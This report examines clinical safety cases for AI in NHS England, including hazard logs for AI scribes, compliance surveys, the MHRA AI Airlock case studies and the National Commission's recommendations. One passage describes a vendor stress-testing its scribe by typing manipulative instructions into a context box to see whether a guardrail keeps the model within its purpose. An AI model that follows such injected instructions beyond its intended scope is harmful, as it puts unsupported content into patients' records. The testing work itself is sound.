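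The team then goes through the ways people will use the system, asks what could go wrong at each point, and enters each hazard in the hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* sets requirements for suppliers on certain national contracts, mostly for general practices and pharmacies. It requires a log that follows every hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or timestamps so that a reader can see what changed and when.

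The safety case report uses the hazard log to argue that the system's remaining risks are acceptable. It describes the system and summarises the hazards and controls. If the argument depends on a restriction, such as not using the tool in children's clinics, the report should state that restriction.

The manufacturer and the deployer each need a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees this work and signs it off. NHS England will not find a supplier compliant with *Clinical Safety* until the supplier has an officer in place. But the officer usually works for the organisation whose system they are approving, so their signature alone isn't external assurance.

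The manufacturer's safety work gets some outside checking. The hospital's officer can challenge the manufacturer's report. For products on those national contracts, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group reviews the supplier's plan, log and report before it issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", and can also ask to watch the system in use. No outside body routinely reviews the hospital's own safety case, the DCB0160 file, or has to approve it before the hospital switches the system on. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, may look at whether a hospital has deployed a technology safely.

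### Why the hospital writes its own case

A manufacturer can't complete the safety argument alone, because some of its controls work only if the hospital operates them. Shahidipour calls these transferred controls. For example, the report for an AI note-taking tool might rely on a clinician checking every note before saving it. The manufacturer can put this instruction in the manual, but it can't ensure that the clinician has time to follow it when the clinic is running 40 minutes late.

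The hospital also knows about local conditions that a manufacturer can miss even after thorough testing. Its patients may have accents that the software handles badly, and its clinics may use templates that the manufacturer never tested. The finished note may go into a page of free text while the prescribing software reads allergies from a separate list. A hospital that copies the manufacturer's safety case under its own name leaves out these local hazards, which DCB0160 is meant to identify.

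### A missing drug allergy

Suppose the hospital from the triage example also buys an ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A woman with a painful knee mentions that penicillin once made her face swell and left her struggling to breathe. The draft describes the knee in detail but omits the reaction to penicillin, and the doctor saves it. Six weeks later, another doctor finds no allergies in her record and prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin.

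This hazard needs an entry in the hazard log. In this invented example, the plan grades severity from minor to catastrophic and likelihood from very low to very high, then combines them into a risk rating from 1 to 5. The hospital accepts ratings of 1 and 2, accepts a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and will not use a system with a risk rated 4 or 5.

The safety team looks for possible causes first, because each cause needs a different control. The microphone may have missed the words, or the speech recognition may have garbled them. The language model may have cut the allergy as a digression when it shortened the transcript. Or the draft may have included the allergy, but the record system failed to copy it to the allergy list. The team can tell these causes apart by comparing the recording, the transcript, the draft and the saved record.

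A severe reaction could kill the patient, so the team grades the severity as major. To estimate likelihood, the team starts with the 40,000 consultations a year in which the hospital's clinics will use the scribe. A sample of old records suggests that 1% of patients mention an allergy missing from their record, or 400 a year. The team runs the scribe on 200 recorded consultations in which a patient mentions an allergy, and the draft omits it in eight, or 4%. At that rate, the scribe would omit about 16 unrecorded allergies a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 31 (2% to 7.7%). The plan defines high likelihood as ten or more events a year, and a major harm with high likelihood is rated 4.

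The obvious control is for the doctor to check the draft. To test this, the team gives doctors 40 drafts of their own consultations with the allergy removed. The doctors miss 14 of the omissions (35%), so even with checking, about six omissions a year would enter the record. Automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output that should be questioned, probably contributes. An omission is also hard to spot because the draft reads well without the missing sentence.

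Six a year is medium likelihood, which lowers the rating to 3. The hospital must still add a further control because a cheap one exists, which is to change the record system so that a doctor cannot save a note without filling in a separate allergy field. In 60 mock consultations with the allergy missing from the draft, the doctors enter it every time. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, 0.8 of the 16 omissions a year would reach the record. With the worst figures from both tests, about 1.5 a year would.

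| Part of the entry | What the log says |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The scribe omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | Missed or garbled speech; the model drops the allergy from the summary; the allergy does not reach the allergy list |
| Effect | A later prescriber gives the drug and the patient has a severe reaction |
| Severity | Major (could kill one patient) |
| Likelihood before controls | High: about 16 omissions a year, from 8 in 200 test consultations |
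| Risk before controls | 4 (the hospital may not use the scribe) |
| Controls | The doctor checks the draft and must fill in a separate allergy field |
| Evidence for the controls | Checking alone caught 26 of 40 planted omissions; with the field, doctors recorded the allergy in 60 of 60 mock consultations |
| Likelihood after controls | Low to medium: at most 0.8 to 1.5 a year on the test results |
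| Remaining risk | 3 (acceptable only if the safety officer explains why further reduction is impractical) |

The safety officer still has to justify the rating of 3. She might argue that having a second person listen to all 40,000 recordings would take more staff than the clinics have. A reviewer could reply that the hospital could send patients a copy of the note and ask them to report mistakes. This would cost very little, and the patient is the one person who certainly knows about the allergy.

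The evidence will also become less reliable over time. Doctors in a mock consultation know they are being watched, but after three months of real clinics they may fill in "no new allergies" without thinking. This would be hard to detect in a random audit, because 100 consultations would contain only about one new allergy. Searching the transcripts for words such as "allergic" would find more cases but miss those in which the speech recognition had failed. Someone therefore has to listen to some of the original audio, and the hospital has to keep it long enough.

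### Entries a reviewer would reject

A less careful log might contain entries like these for the same hazard. Each could be true, but none gives a reviewer reason to believe the control works.

| Entry | What is wrong with it | What the reviewer would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinician reviews every note." | It describes a rule, and nobody has measured how often reviewers notice a missing allergy | A test with planted omissions |
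| "The supplier reports 99% accuracy." | The figure may count words, and the allergy may be one word in a thousand | The omission rate for allergies in consultations like the hospital's |
| "All users have completed training." | Attendance records do not show what people do in clinic | An audit of saved notes after the training |
| "The pilot produced no incidents." | A pilot of 300 consultations would include about three new allergies | A test set with many more allergies |
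| "The screen reminds users to check the draft." | Users may stop reading the reminder | A change to the design, or proof that the reminder alters behaviour |

The pilot entry is weak evidence, although it is the most tempting to rely on because it looks like data. The pilot included only three new allergies. Even if somebody had compared every note with its recording, a scribe that omitted 63% of new allergies would still have had a 5% chance of omitting none of the three.

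In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), ranks warnings, such as the on-screen reminder, as the lowest level of risk reduction. It says manufacturers should generally improve the design or add other protection before relying on them. The required allergy field fits that advice better than another line of text would.

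### What NHS England asks of AI scribes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks a hospital to assign a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report, and complete its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring framework under DCB0160. The hospital must also assess the risks to patients' data. Users have to review and approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it. The guidance lists missing critical information as a hazard and tells hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, including tests by the kinds of clinician who will use the product.

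After deployment, the hospital should audit the scribe's notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These duties also apply during a pilot, which may last no longer than four months.

NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but it offers limited assurance because suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier, according to its page *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. In May 2026 the page still listed example hazard logs and safety cases as forthcoming, although national planning guidance was already telling NHS organisations to deploy scribes "at pace".

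In July 2026 the MHRA decided that a product intended solely to transcribe or summarise a consultation, for a clinician to review, is not a medical device, which made the hospital's file more important than before. The same applies to a product that drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions the speakers named. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, or that orders tests by itself, is a device. NHS England's guidance had previously said that a scribe that used generative AI to summarise would probably be a device, and its registry had required suppliers to hold at least the lowest class of device registration.

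Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, which includes its advertising claims. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes do the same thing, but only one is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to this result. The college argues that a summarising tool decides what is important enough to include, so it influences clinical decisions however its maker describes it. The college also expects individual clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for omissions.

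The allergy example supports the college on the first point, since the omission in the draft led directly to the wrong prescription. It is less clear how much protection patients have lost. Under UK rules, an outside body certifies devices only from Class IIa upwards, so a Class I scribe could reach hospitals without independent review of its file. Registration did bring a duty to monitor safety after the sale. Without it, that monitoring depends on the contract and the two safety cases.

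NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, therefore tells hospital boards to ensure their contracts let them audit the supplier and respond to emerging risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Boards also need a process for noticing new functions that could turn the product into a medical device. For the imagined hospital, a model update would be a reason to rerun the 200 test consultations.

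### Safety cases for machine learning

The hospital can measure how often the scribe omits an allergy, but only the manufacturer can trace the fault to the training data or the model. DCB0129 doesn't specify how to build the part of the safety argument that covers the training data and the model. The University of York developed a method for this, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS).

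AMLAS starts with the safety requirements of the whole system and applies them to the machine-learning component in six stages. For the scribe, the system requirement might be that an allergy mentioned in a consultation reaches the record. In the first stage, scoping, the developers work out how the model could cause a failure. They then set a requirement for the model, perhaps that it omits no more than one allergy in 200, even when the room is noisy or the patient has a strong accent.

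In the data stage, the developers check whether the training and test sets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for that requirement. If the sets include few patients with strong accents, the developers have to collect more data from such patients. They then train the model, logging the decisions that affect safety, and verify it on data that the development team has not seen. Once the model is connected to the rest of the system, they check that it still meets the requirement. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and the completed templates together form a safety case for the model.

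Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked whether the method suits health care. The team came from the University of York, two AI companies (Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator) and NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's technology. They held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers, one of software that reads mammograms and the other of software that predicts which patients will need emergency care.

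Both manufacturers thought they could follow AMLAS, and they already did much of it, such as testing on data held back from training. But they set targets for measures such as sensitivity and treated a model that met them as safe, rather than deriving the model's safety requirements from the hazards of the wider system. The mammogram company said it was "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety", though it added that the safety of the whole system involved more than the model's scores. The other company wanted an area under the curve above 0.80, which a model could achieve while still missing many of the patients who most needed help.

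The workshops also exposed gaps in AMLAS. The method ended at deployment, although a model can get worse afterwards. It gave too little guidance on the hospital's role and on when to involve clinicians, and it did not explicitly require checks for bias against particular groups of patients. Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was appropriate for health care if someone wrote supplementary guidance. That conclusion is reasonable given what two manufacturers told them, but the workshops tested whether companies found the method sensible. Nobody built a complete safety case with it and checked whether the product became safer. Some members of the team also worked at the university that had designed AMLAS.

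More recently, Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, suggests five points in the DCB process where safety officers could use tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. If such a tool showed that a sepsis model relied heavily on which ward a patient was in, the officer could record that as a hazard. Gigiu's worked example, a simulated sepsis warning system, shows where the evidence would go in the documents, but whether real safety officers would catch more hazards this way has not been tested.

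### How many systems have a safety case

Hospitals usually can't show that they have written the documents the two standards require. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking which digital technologies they used and whether each met the standards. The organisations were hospital and other NHS trusts, and integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in each region. The replies covered 14,848 technologies, according to BMJ Group. The organisations had no documented safety assurance for 70% of them, and only 17% were fully assured.

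Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* gives a slightly different total of 14,747 deployments at the 178 organisations that supplied data. It also reports that the median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its technologies. The overall figure of 17% is lower, which suggests that organisations with more technologies tended to assure a smaller share of them.

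The survey covered all digital technology, so it does not give a rate for AI. A missing document also does not prove that a system is dangerous, since a trust may have assessed the system years ago and lost the file. The researchers counted documents but did not grade them, so some of the 17% may have logs full of entries like the rejected ones above.

In August 2026 members of the same team published an analysis of the causes in *BMJ Innovations*, using figures on safety officers' hours and the comments organisations wrote in their replies. BMJ Group's summary lists four causes that reinforce one another: staff understood the standards poorly, governance was immature, the assurance process did not work well, and organisations treated the safety officer's role as an extra duty for someone with another job. Thirty-seven organisations had refused the original request under a legal exemption,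 most often because answering would take too much time or money. Many of those said the information was inaccessible or that they had no central register of their systems, without which a hospital can't know which safety cases are missing.

The organisations had on average the equivalent of one full-time safety officer, and the comments suggested that even this overstated the time available. Digital Health's figures work out at about 83 technologies per organisation. If one officer works 220 days a year and divides that time evenly, each technology gets less than three days a year for the whole cycle of hazards, tests, sign-off and monitoring. An old, stable system may need less than that, but dealing with the allergy hazard alone would take more.

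The researchers acknowledge that their analysis has limits. Comments on a form contain less detail than interviews, and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. They also left out general practices and adult social care, so the compliance rate there is unknown. The staffing figures are more reliable, though only 163 organisations supplied them.

The researchers want the Care Quality Commission to enforce the standards and safety officers to have a proper career structure. They also propose that a central body assess each product while hospitals manage the local risks. This could save a lot of work, since hospitals across England may be writing about the same faults in the same product. Each hospital would still need its own safety case, because a central assessor would not know, for example, that allergies recorded in one hospital's notes never reach its allergy list.

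### From "have regard to" to "must comply"

The law itself may partly explain the poor compliance. NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but the Health and Social Care Act 2012, under which it publishes them, originally required NHS bodies only to "have regard to" them. A body with that duty has to consider a standard and should have a good reason for departing from it. Oskrochi and colleagues found that nobody routinely monitored or enforced compliance, so a hospital that departed from the standards without a reason was unlikely to be challenged.

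Parliament has since strengthened the Act. A change that took effect on July 7, 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, on February 5, 2026, allowed the duty to also cover IT suppliers. However, NHS England says that the 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 still carry the weaker "have regard to" duty. Future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), a public consultation on proposed revisions to the standards, ran from June 29 to September 11. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified gaps in them, including in their coverage of AI. Participants also widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products and called for clearer consequences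 for organisations that ignore the rules.

NHS England has promised a report on the responses and its plans for the standards, but apparently had not published it by early December 2026. In October, National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reported that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care.

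### Paperwork and belief

A stronger legal duty would produce more safety cases, but that may do little good if people write them to confirm what they already believe. Someone writing a safety case knows before starting that it will conclude the system is acceptably safe. She looks for evidence that supports this conclusion, a colleague with the same deadline reads the draft, and the hospital may already have signed the contract. Under those conditions, a long safety case could be worse than none, because it would reassure people who might otherwise have asked questions.

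In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues that organisations have reduced the standards to a documentation exercise to satisfy procurement. This is a fair description of some current practice. Flashman still calls the standards the right instrument and wants to keep them.

The best reason for keeping safety cases is that a written argument gives an outside reviewer specific claims to challenge. A reviewer who reads "the clinician reviews every note" in the hazard log can ask for the test results, and if there are none, she has found a weakness within minutes. Without the log, she would first have to think of the hazard herself, such as an allergy missing from a note, and then persuade a busy manager that it mattered. The process still works when the author believes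 the system is safe, as long as someone who doesn't share that belief reads the file.

Hospitals can also make it harder for authors to simply confirm what they already believe. They can set the acceptable omission rate in the plan before anyone runs the scribe, and have someone other than the author choose the test consultations. A reviewer can also check the log's version history for a control that failed its test, a risk rating that rose after an incident, or a launch that the safety officer delayed. If a log covering several years and dozens of hazards shows none of these, the reviewer should suspect that the tests were too easy or that nobody ran them.

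None of this helps with a hazard that nobody thought of. Two of Flashman's proposals address that problem. One would involve patients in the process, and the other would connect reports of digital incidents to the NHS's national system for learning from patient safety events. A hospital could then log a hazard that had already harmed a patient elsewhere.

He also proposes giving safety officers more time, authority and protection. A safety officer depends on the organisation she is judging, just as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants that paid them. With less than three days a year for each system and a launch date already set, she will find it much easier to complete the file than to argue for a delay.

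## The MHRA AI Airlock and the proposal for staged authorisation

Under UK rules, an AI scribe that only summarises consultations is not a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses is. A language model can cross that line without anyone intending it, for instance by recording a finding that nobody mentioned. The rules set no threshold for how often this must happen before it matters. The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, runs the AI Airlock to work out what evidence would settle such questions. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the regulator and developers test existing rules on real products and look for gaps.

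The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products chosen from 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). It examined how to keep a generative AI product within its intended purpose and how to monitor and update AI devices after launch. A third question concerned AI diagnostics that work on samples such as tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so a program that reads slides accurately in one laboratory may do worse in another, and a developer has to decide how many laboratories to test in.

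The developer and the MHRA first turn the question into hypotheses. They then explore it in up to three settings: a workshop where regulators, clinicians and companies discuss invented scenarios, a virtual test on simulated data, and a real-world test. The developer writes up the results, which the MHRA can draw on when it revises its guidance. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published in July, contains the seven write-ups. The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on the tests, but the developers did all the virtual and real-world testing and all the analysis. The MHRA says the write-ups are not its policy.

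### A scribe that adds to the consultation

TORTUS is an ambient scribe used in British hospitals, general practices and emergency services. Its language model drafts notes and referral letters. Before the MHRA's July 2026 decision on scribes, the company had certified TORTUS as a Class I device, which requires no outside review.

TORTUS wanted to know how often its drafts contained unsupported material that could influence a clinical decision. It called this "scope drift", because a tool meant for paperwork would then be affecting diagnosis or treatment. It also wanted to know whether two existing safety mechanisms, The Shell and the Context Guardrail, reduced this. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support. The Context Guardrail screens extra information that clinicians type in, and is meant to stop them from instructing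 the model to do something outside its purpose.

To measure drift, the company split each note into short passages and checked each one against the transcript. For each unsupported passage, it asked another language model, GPT-5.2, three yes-or-no questions: whether the passage would lead to a new or changed diagnosis, whether it would lead to a change in medication, and whether it could plausibly affect a clinical decision in some other way. If any answer for any passage was "yes", the company counted the whole note as drifting.

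One draft recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, though nothing in the transcript supported this. A later doctor might then be slower to consider an occupational lung disease. Another draft included advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given, so the record would wrongly show that somebody had warned the patient.

The virtual test used 492 consultations, nearly all from public research collections of simulated or expert-written dialogues, and the statistical results cover 100 of them. TORTUS typed a troublesome instruction into the context box for every one. For the real-world test, the company reran 580 consultations in the background with the mechanisms on and off, without storing the records or affecting the notes that clinicians saw.

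| The Shell | Context Guardrail | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% |
| On | On | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly works on this measure. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulated consultations, but the company's statistical model showed no significant effect in the real ones. TORTUS attributes this to real users rarely trying to manipulate the system. That is probably right, although only 87 of the 580 real consultations had anything in the context box, too few to reveal much about a rare kind of misuse. One of the test instructions also asked for the patient's most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a doctor could type without meaning to manipulate the system.

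With both mechanisms on, one real note in five (with a margin of error of about three percentage points) still contained an unsupported passage that the grading model flagged as potentially affecting a decision. The executive summary omits this figure and instead reports that drift fell from 2.9% to 1.3% of passages. Both figures can be correct because a note has many passages. If a note had 20 passages, each with an independent 1.2% chance of drifting, the chance of at least one drifting would be 1 − 0.988^20, or about 21%. A hospital needs the figure per note because the whole note goes into the patient's record.

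For another part of the project, TORTUS collected data on 53,681 consultations in seven days. If a fifth of the drafts from those consultations contained unsupported passages, that would be more than 10,000 drafts in a week. Clinicians are supposed to correct the drafts, but the test did not measure how many unsupported passages they caught, or whether any they missed caused harm.

### What the test could not detect

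The missing penicillin allergy in the previous section would not have counted as drift, because TORTUS looked only at what the model added to a note and excluded omissions to keep the analysis manageable. Its other main measure, precision, also misses omissions. Precision is the share of passages that the transcript or the clinician's typed context supports, so a note that leaves out the allergy and gets everything else right has a precision of 1. In 1,745 real consultations, precision rose from 0.970 to 0.989 with both mechanisms on.

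The test also assumed the transcript was correct. If the speech recognition gets a word wrong and the note repeats it, the passage passes because it matches the transcript. Workshop participants gave the example of "pain since CT" being transcribed as "pain since C tea". A reader would probably spot that error, but not a wrong dose. Some participants expected companies to eventually have to keep the audio, because they saw it as the legal record of what people said.

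TORTUS had hoped to develop its questions with the workshop participants and have clinicians apply them to a set of notes, which would have given it human verdicts to compare its measures with. The workshop didn't get to writing the questions, so the company finished them later and, short of time, used a language model to grade the notes. A reviewer would want several clinicians to grade a sample of the same notes without seeing the model's answers. The clinicians might find the model too strict, since most of the drift in the simulated notes was of the "other" kind and little of it involved a diagnosis or prescription. They might also find things the model missed.

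Neither the workshop nor TORTUS could say how much drift should move a scribe into a higher class. TORTUS argues that classifying language-model products by intended purpose alone may not be enough, because they can act like higher-risk devices whatever their makers intend. The introduction to this part of the MHRA collection takes the more traditional view that an invented finding is a fault to be controlled and monitored, and that only functions the maker designs or tolerates on purpose suggest a new intended purpose. The traditional view has a practical advantage, because a regulator has to classify a product before it goes on sale, when nobody yet knows its error rate in real clinics. But if the error rate doesn't affect the class, somebody has to check it after the sale, and nobody outside the company routinely does this for a self-certified product.

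### A weight-loss coach that reads blood tests

The second case study, which produced no error rates, examined Nu, a chatbot from the digital health company Numan. Nu advises people on Numan's weight-loss programme about food, exercise and habits. Many of these patients take anti-obesity drugs, but Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product and not a medical device. The company was considering letting Nu explain blood test results and remember a patient's history, and wanted to know at what point Nu would become a medical device.

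Numan took a series of hypothetical versions of Nu to a workshop. The first gave only general wellbeing support. Later versions used non-clinical data about the patient, then clinician-reviewed blood results, and finally a long-term memory of earlier conversations. Numan also varied the wording of the intended purpose to see whether this changed how people judged the same product.

Participants were most concerned about the versions that interpreted clinical data for a particular person. Telling everyone that fibre is good for them seemed less sensitive than telling one patient what her blood sugar result means. Participants also doubted that a disclaimer such as "not medical advice" would keep a product outside the rules if its functions encouraged people to rely on it for health advice. They did not agree on a threshold, which Numan concluded depends on the combination of data, function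 and context.

All this concerned Nu's legal status. A patient would probably ask first whether Nu would explain a blood test correctly, which is a separate question. Numan has a second language model, Aegis, which checks Nu's messages after they are sent, using the same criteria that clinicians and coaches use to review conversations. The company also asked whether Aegis would be regulated if it began checking messages before patients saw them. If so, the company could have a regulatory reason to leave the safety check until after patients had read the messages, which would be an odd result.

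### How much weight the case studies can bear

The case studies are weak as external assurance because TORTUS chose the data, ran the test, picked the grader and wrote the conclusions. One conclusion is that all scribes should consider having a hallucination reduction system, and TORTUS already sells a scribe with one. Outsiders can't rerun the real-world test on the same consultations because the company didn't keep them. This was right for patients' privacy, but readers have to take the results on trust. The simulated consultations are mostly public, so an independent team with access to the product could repeat the simulated test.

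The report also contains errors that an outside check should have caught. With both mechanisms on, it lists "other" drift in 12% of the simulated notes but drift of any kind in only 10%, which is impossible. The 30% in the table above also looks like a misprint. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.46 for a rate of 30%, but TORTUS gives 0.49, which fits a rate of about 40%. A rate of about 40% also fits the company's finding that the guardrail made no difference in real use. Neither error changes the conclusion about The Shell, but they suggest that nobody independent checked the figures before publication.

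There are still reasons to take the study seriously. The company reported that one of its two safety mechanisms had no measurable effect on real patients' notes, and that 39% of real drafts drifted without either mechanism. It would have left these findings out if it had wanted only an advertisement. The regulator's involvement also led the company to address a precise question and publish the answer, including the standard deviations that expose the misprint. Most hospitals buying a scribe get much less than this. The results are best read as a developer's evidence on a question that a regulator helped to choose. An independent reviewer could build on them, but they are not a substitute for independent review.

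Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* proposes national platforms that would test algorithms independently, using shared methods and benchmark datasets. For AI scribes, such a platform could run every product on the same recordings and have the same clinicians mark additions and omissions in the resulting notes. Buyers could then compare products, which they can't do when each company designs its own measure.

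The MHRA found in this phase that real-world performance can be hard to reproduce in controlled settings. In the TORTUS results, for example, drift with both mechanisms on was twice as common in real notes as in simulated ones, even though the simulated consultations included many deliberate provocations. The MHRA also warns that people may check a device's output less carefully as they come to trust it, so a developer who relies on human review as a safeguard should keep monitoring the reviewers.

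### The National Commission and its evidence

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body with no legal powers, to recommend a new set of rules. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chairs the Commission. Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, is deputy chair. The Airlock contributed to the Commission's evidence.

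The Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, about two-thirds from individuals and the rest from organisations, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of these respondents, 73% disagreed or strongly disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance, the collection of safety data once a product is in use.

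People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, and those who are content with the rules have less reason to respond, so the 73% doesn't measure opinion among clinicians or the public. The people who called the framework insufficient may also want opposite changes, as when a company finds it too slow and a patient finds it too lax. The agreement on clinical evidence and surveillance is more informative because those respondents want similar changes.

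The Commission had better evidence on public opinion. The Health Foundation charity and the polling company Ipsos held workshops in March and April 2026 with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first, treated human oversight as a condition for using AI at all, and said that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. The sample is too small for percentages, but participants had time to hear the arguments before giving a view.

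### Four recommendations

The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists four of them first.

The most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. A new AI model would go into use early, under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice. HTN reports that the early stages could run through partnerships with health care providers that can show they are ready for AI. Utah has tried something similar for AI prescription renewals, with phased physician review. Staged authorisation differs from a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer alter a product the regulator has already authorised.

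The second recommendation is to monitor AI devices continuously throughout their working life. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a defined way to tell the regulator that a product was getting worse. The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians in the UK report suspected problems with medicines and devices.

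Third, members of the public should be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. The MHRA already publishes interactive profiles of reported side effects for medicines. A similar service for AI would help the doctor in the earlier example find out whether a triage tool had failed elsewhere. However, a product with many reports may simply have many users, or users who are unusually alert to problems.

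The fourth is stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. A staged system would depend on these powers, because a company with a product already in hospitals has a strong incentive to resist an order to withdraw it.

Some of the Commission's less prominent recommendations are directly relevant to scribes and triage tools. The Commission found that companies self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves the risks poorly understood, and that some of these products may need more oversight before use. It also wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to state who is responsible for each risk control.

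### What would move a product to the next stage

The foreword to the Commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), calls for a system that keeps out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". Under staged authorisation, someone has to decide what "ready" means at each step. The MHRA's announcement mentions real-world safety and performance, and HTN's account mentions extra risk controls and evidence gathering, but neither gives a number of patients, an acceptable failure rate or a time limit.

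Suppose the MHRA let the scribe from the previous section into a first stage and required proof that it omits fewer than one newly mentioned allergy in 200 before it could move on. By the rule of three, the hospitals would need to see about 600 such allergies without an omission. About one consultation in 100 includes a newly mentioned allergy, so they would need about 60,000 consultations. The hospital in our example, with 40,000 consultations a year, would take 18 months. Ten hospitals of the same size could do it in about eight weeks if each had someone to listen to the recordings and find the allergies.

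Detecting a bad product would take much less time. If the scribe omitted 4% of allergies, as it did in the hospital's own test, there would be a 95% chance of at least one omission among the first 75 allergies. Reaching 75 would take 7,500 consultations, or about ten weeks at one hospital. A supervised first stage can therefore stop a bad product fairly quickly, but clearing a good one takes far longer, and everyone involved would be under pressure to move on before that was finished.

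### Who carries the risk

The obvious objection is that patients would bear the risk of the early stages. In the scribe example, about three of those first 75 allergies would be missing from the draft, and going by the earlier test, doctors would probably leave one of the three omissions uncorrected in the record. One dangerous gap in 7,500 consultations may be acceptable in order to find the fault. But the patient affected may not know that the product was being used on a trial basis, whereas a volunteer in a clinical trial has agreed to take part. The Commission recommends telling patients, in a "proportionate" way, when AI is used in their care, but the MHRA's announcement doesn't say whether a patient could refuse an early-stage product.

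If something goes wrong, she also needs someone to hold responsible. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a claim would have to be against a person or an organisation. The Commission asks the health department and the devolved authorities to ensure patients have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. That would be easier if the contracts already set out who was responsible for what.

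How much the risk would increase depends on the product. A self-declared Class I product can now reach patients with no independent review, so a supervised first stage would protect them more. For a diagnostic program that would otherwise need an outside body's approval before use, an early stage could protect patients less, at least for a while. The case for staged authorisation is strongest where the alternative is no check at all, or where the question can't be answered by tests before launch, as with TORTUS's guardrail.

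The other serious objection is about capacity. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, welcomed the report but said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the people, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The many missing safety cases in English hospitals give reason to doubt that it does, since a hospital that can't list its own software can't supervise an AI system under staged authorisation.

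The Commission would begin with providers that are ready for AI, and give the others a self-assessment toolkit and a shared store of good practice. Starting with the best-prepared hospitals would protect the first patients but make the evidence less representative. A scribe that does well where an experienced safety team checks the audio each week may do worse in hospitals where nobody has time to, and fuller authorisation would allow its use in those hospitals too. The later stages should therefore include at least one ordinary hospital.

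Rosie Benneyworth is interim chief executive of HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England's health service. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), she supports shared responsibility and regulation throughout a product's life, but says that the safety implications of ambient voice tools are not fully understood, although their use is accelerating. HSSIB has opened an investigation into their use in hospitals. These tools are in effect already in the early stage of staged authorisation, but without the supervision it would involve.

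### The government's reply

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, but on staged authorisation it has so far promised only to explore new pathways, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Other commitments have dates. The MHRA was to issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and in 2027 it will start consulting on which products count as devices and how to classify them. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

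The Airlock's third phase opened for applications on the same day and will focus on monitoring products after launch. The health department is giving the programme £1.2 million a year until 2029. That would pay for about one audit a year at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, based on their cost estimates for the largest AI companies. Developers will therefore probably keep running most of the tests themselves.

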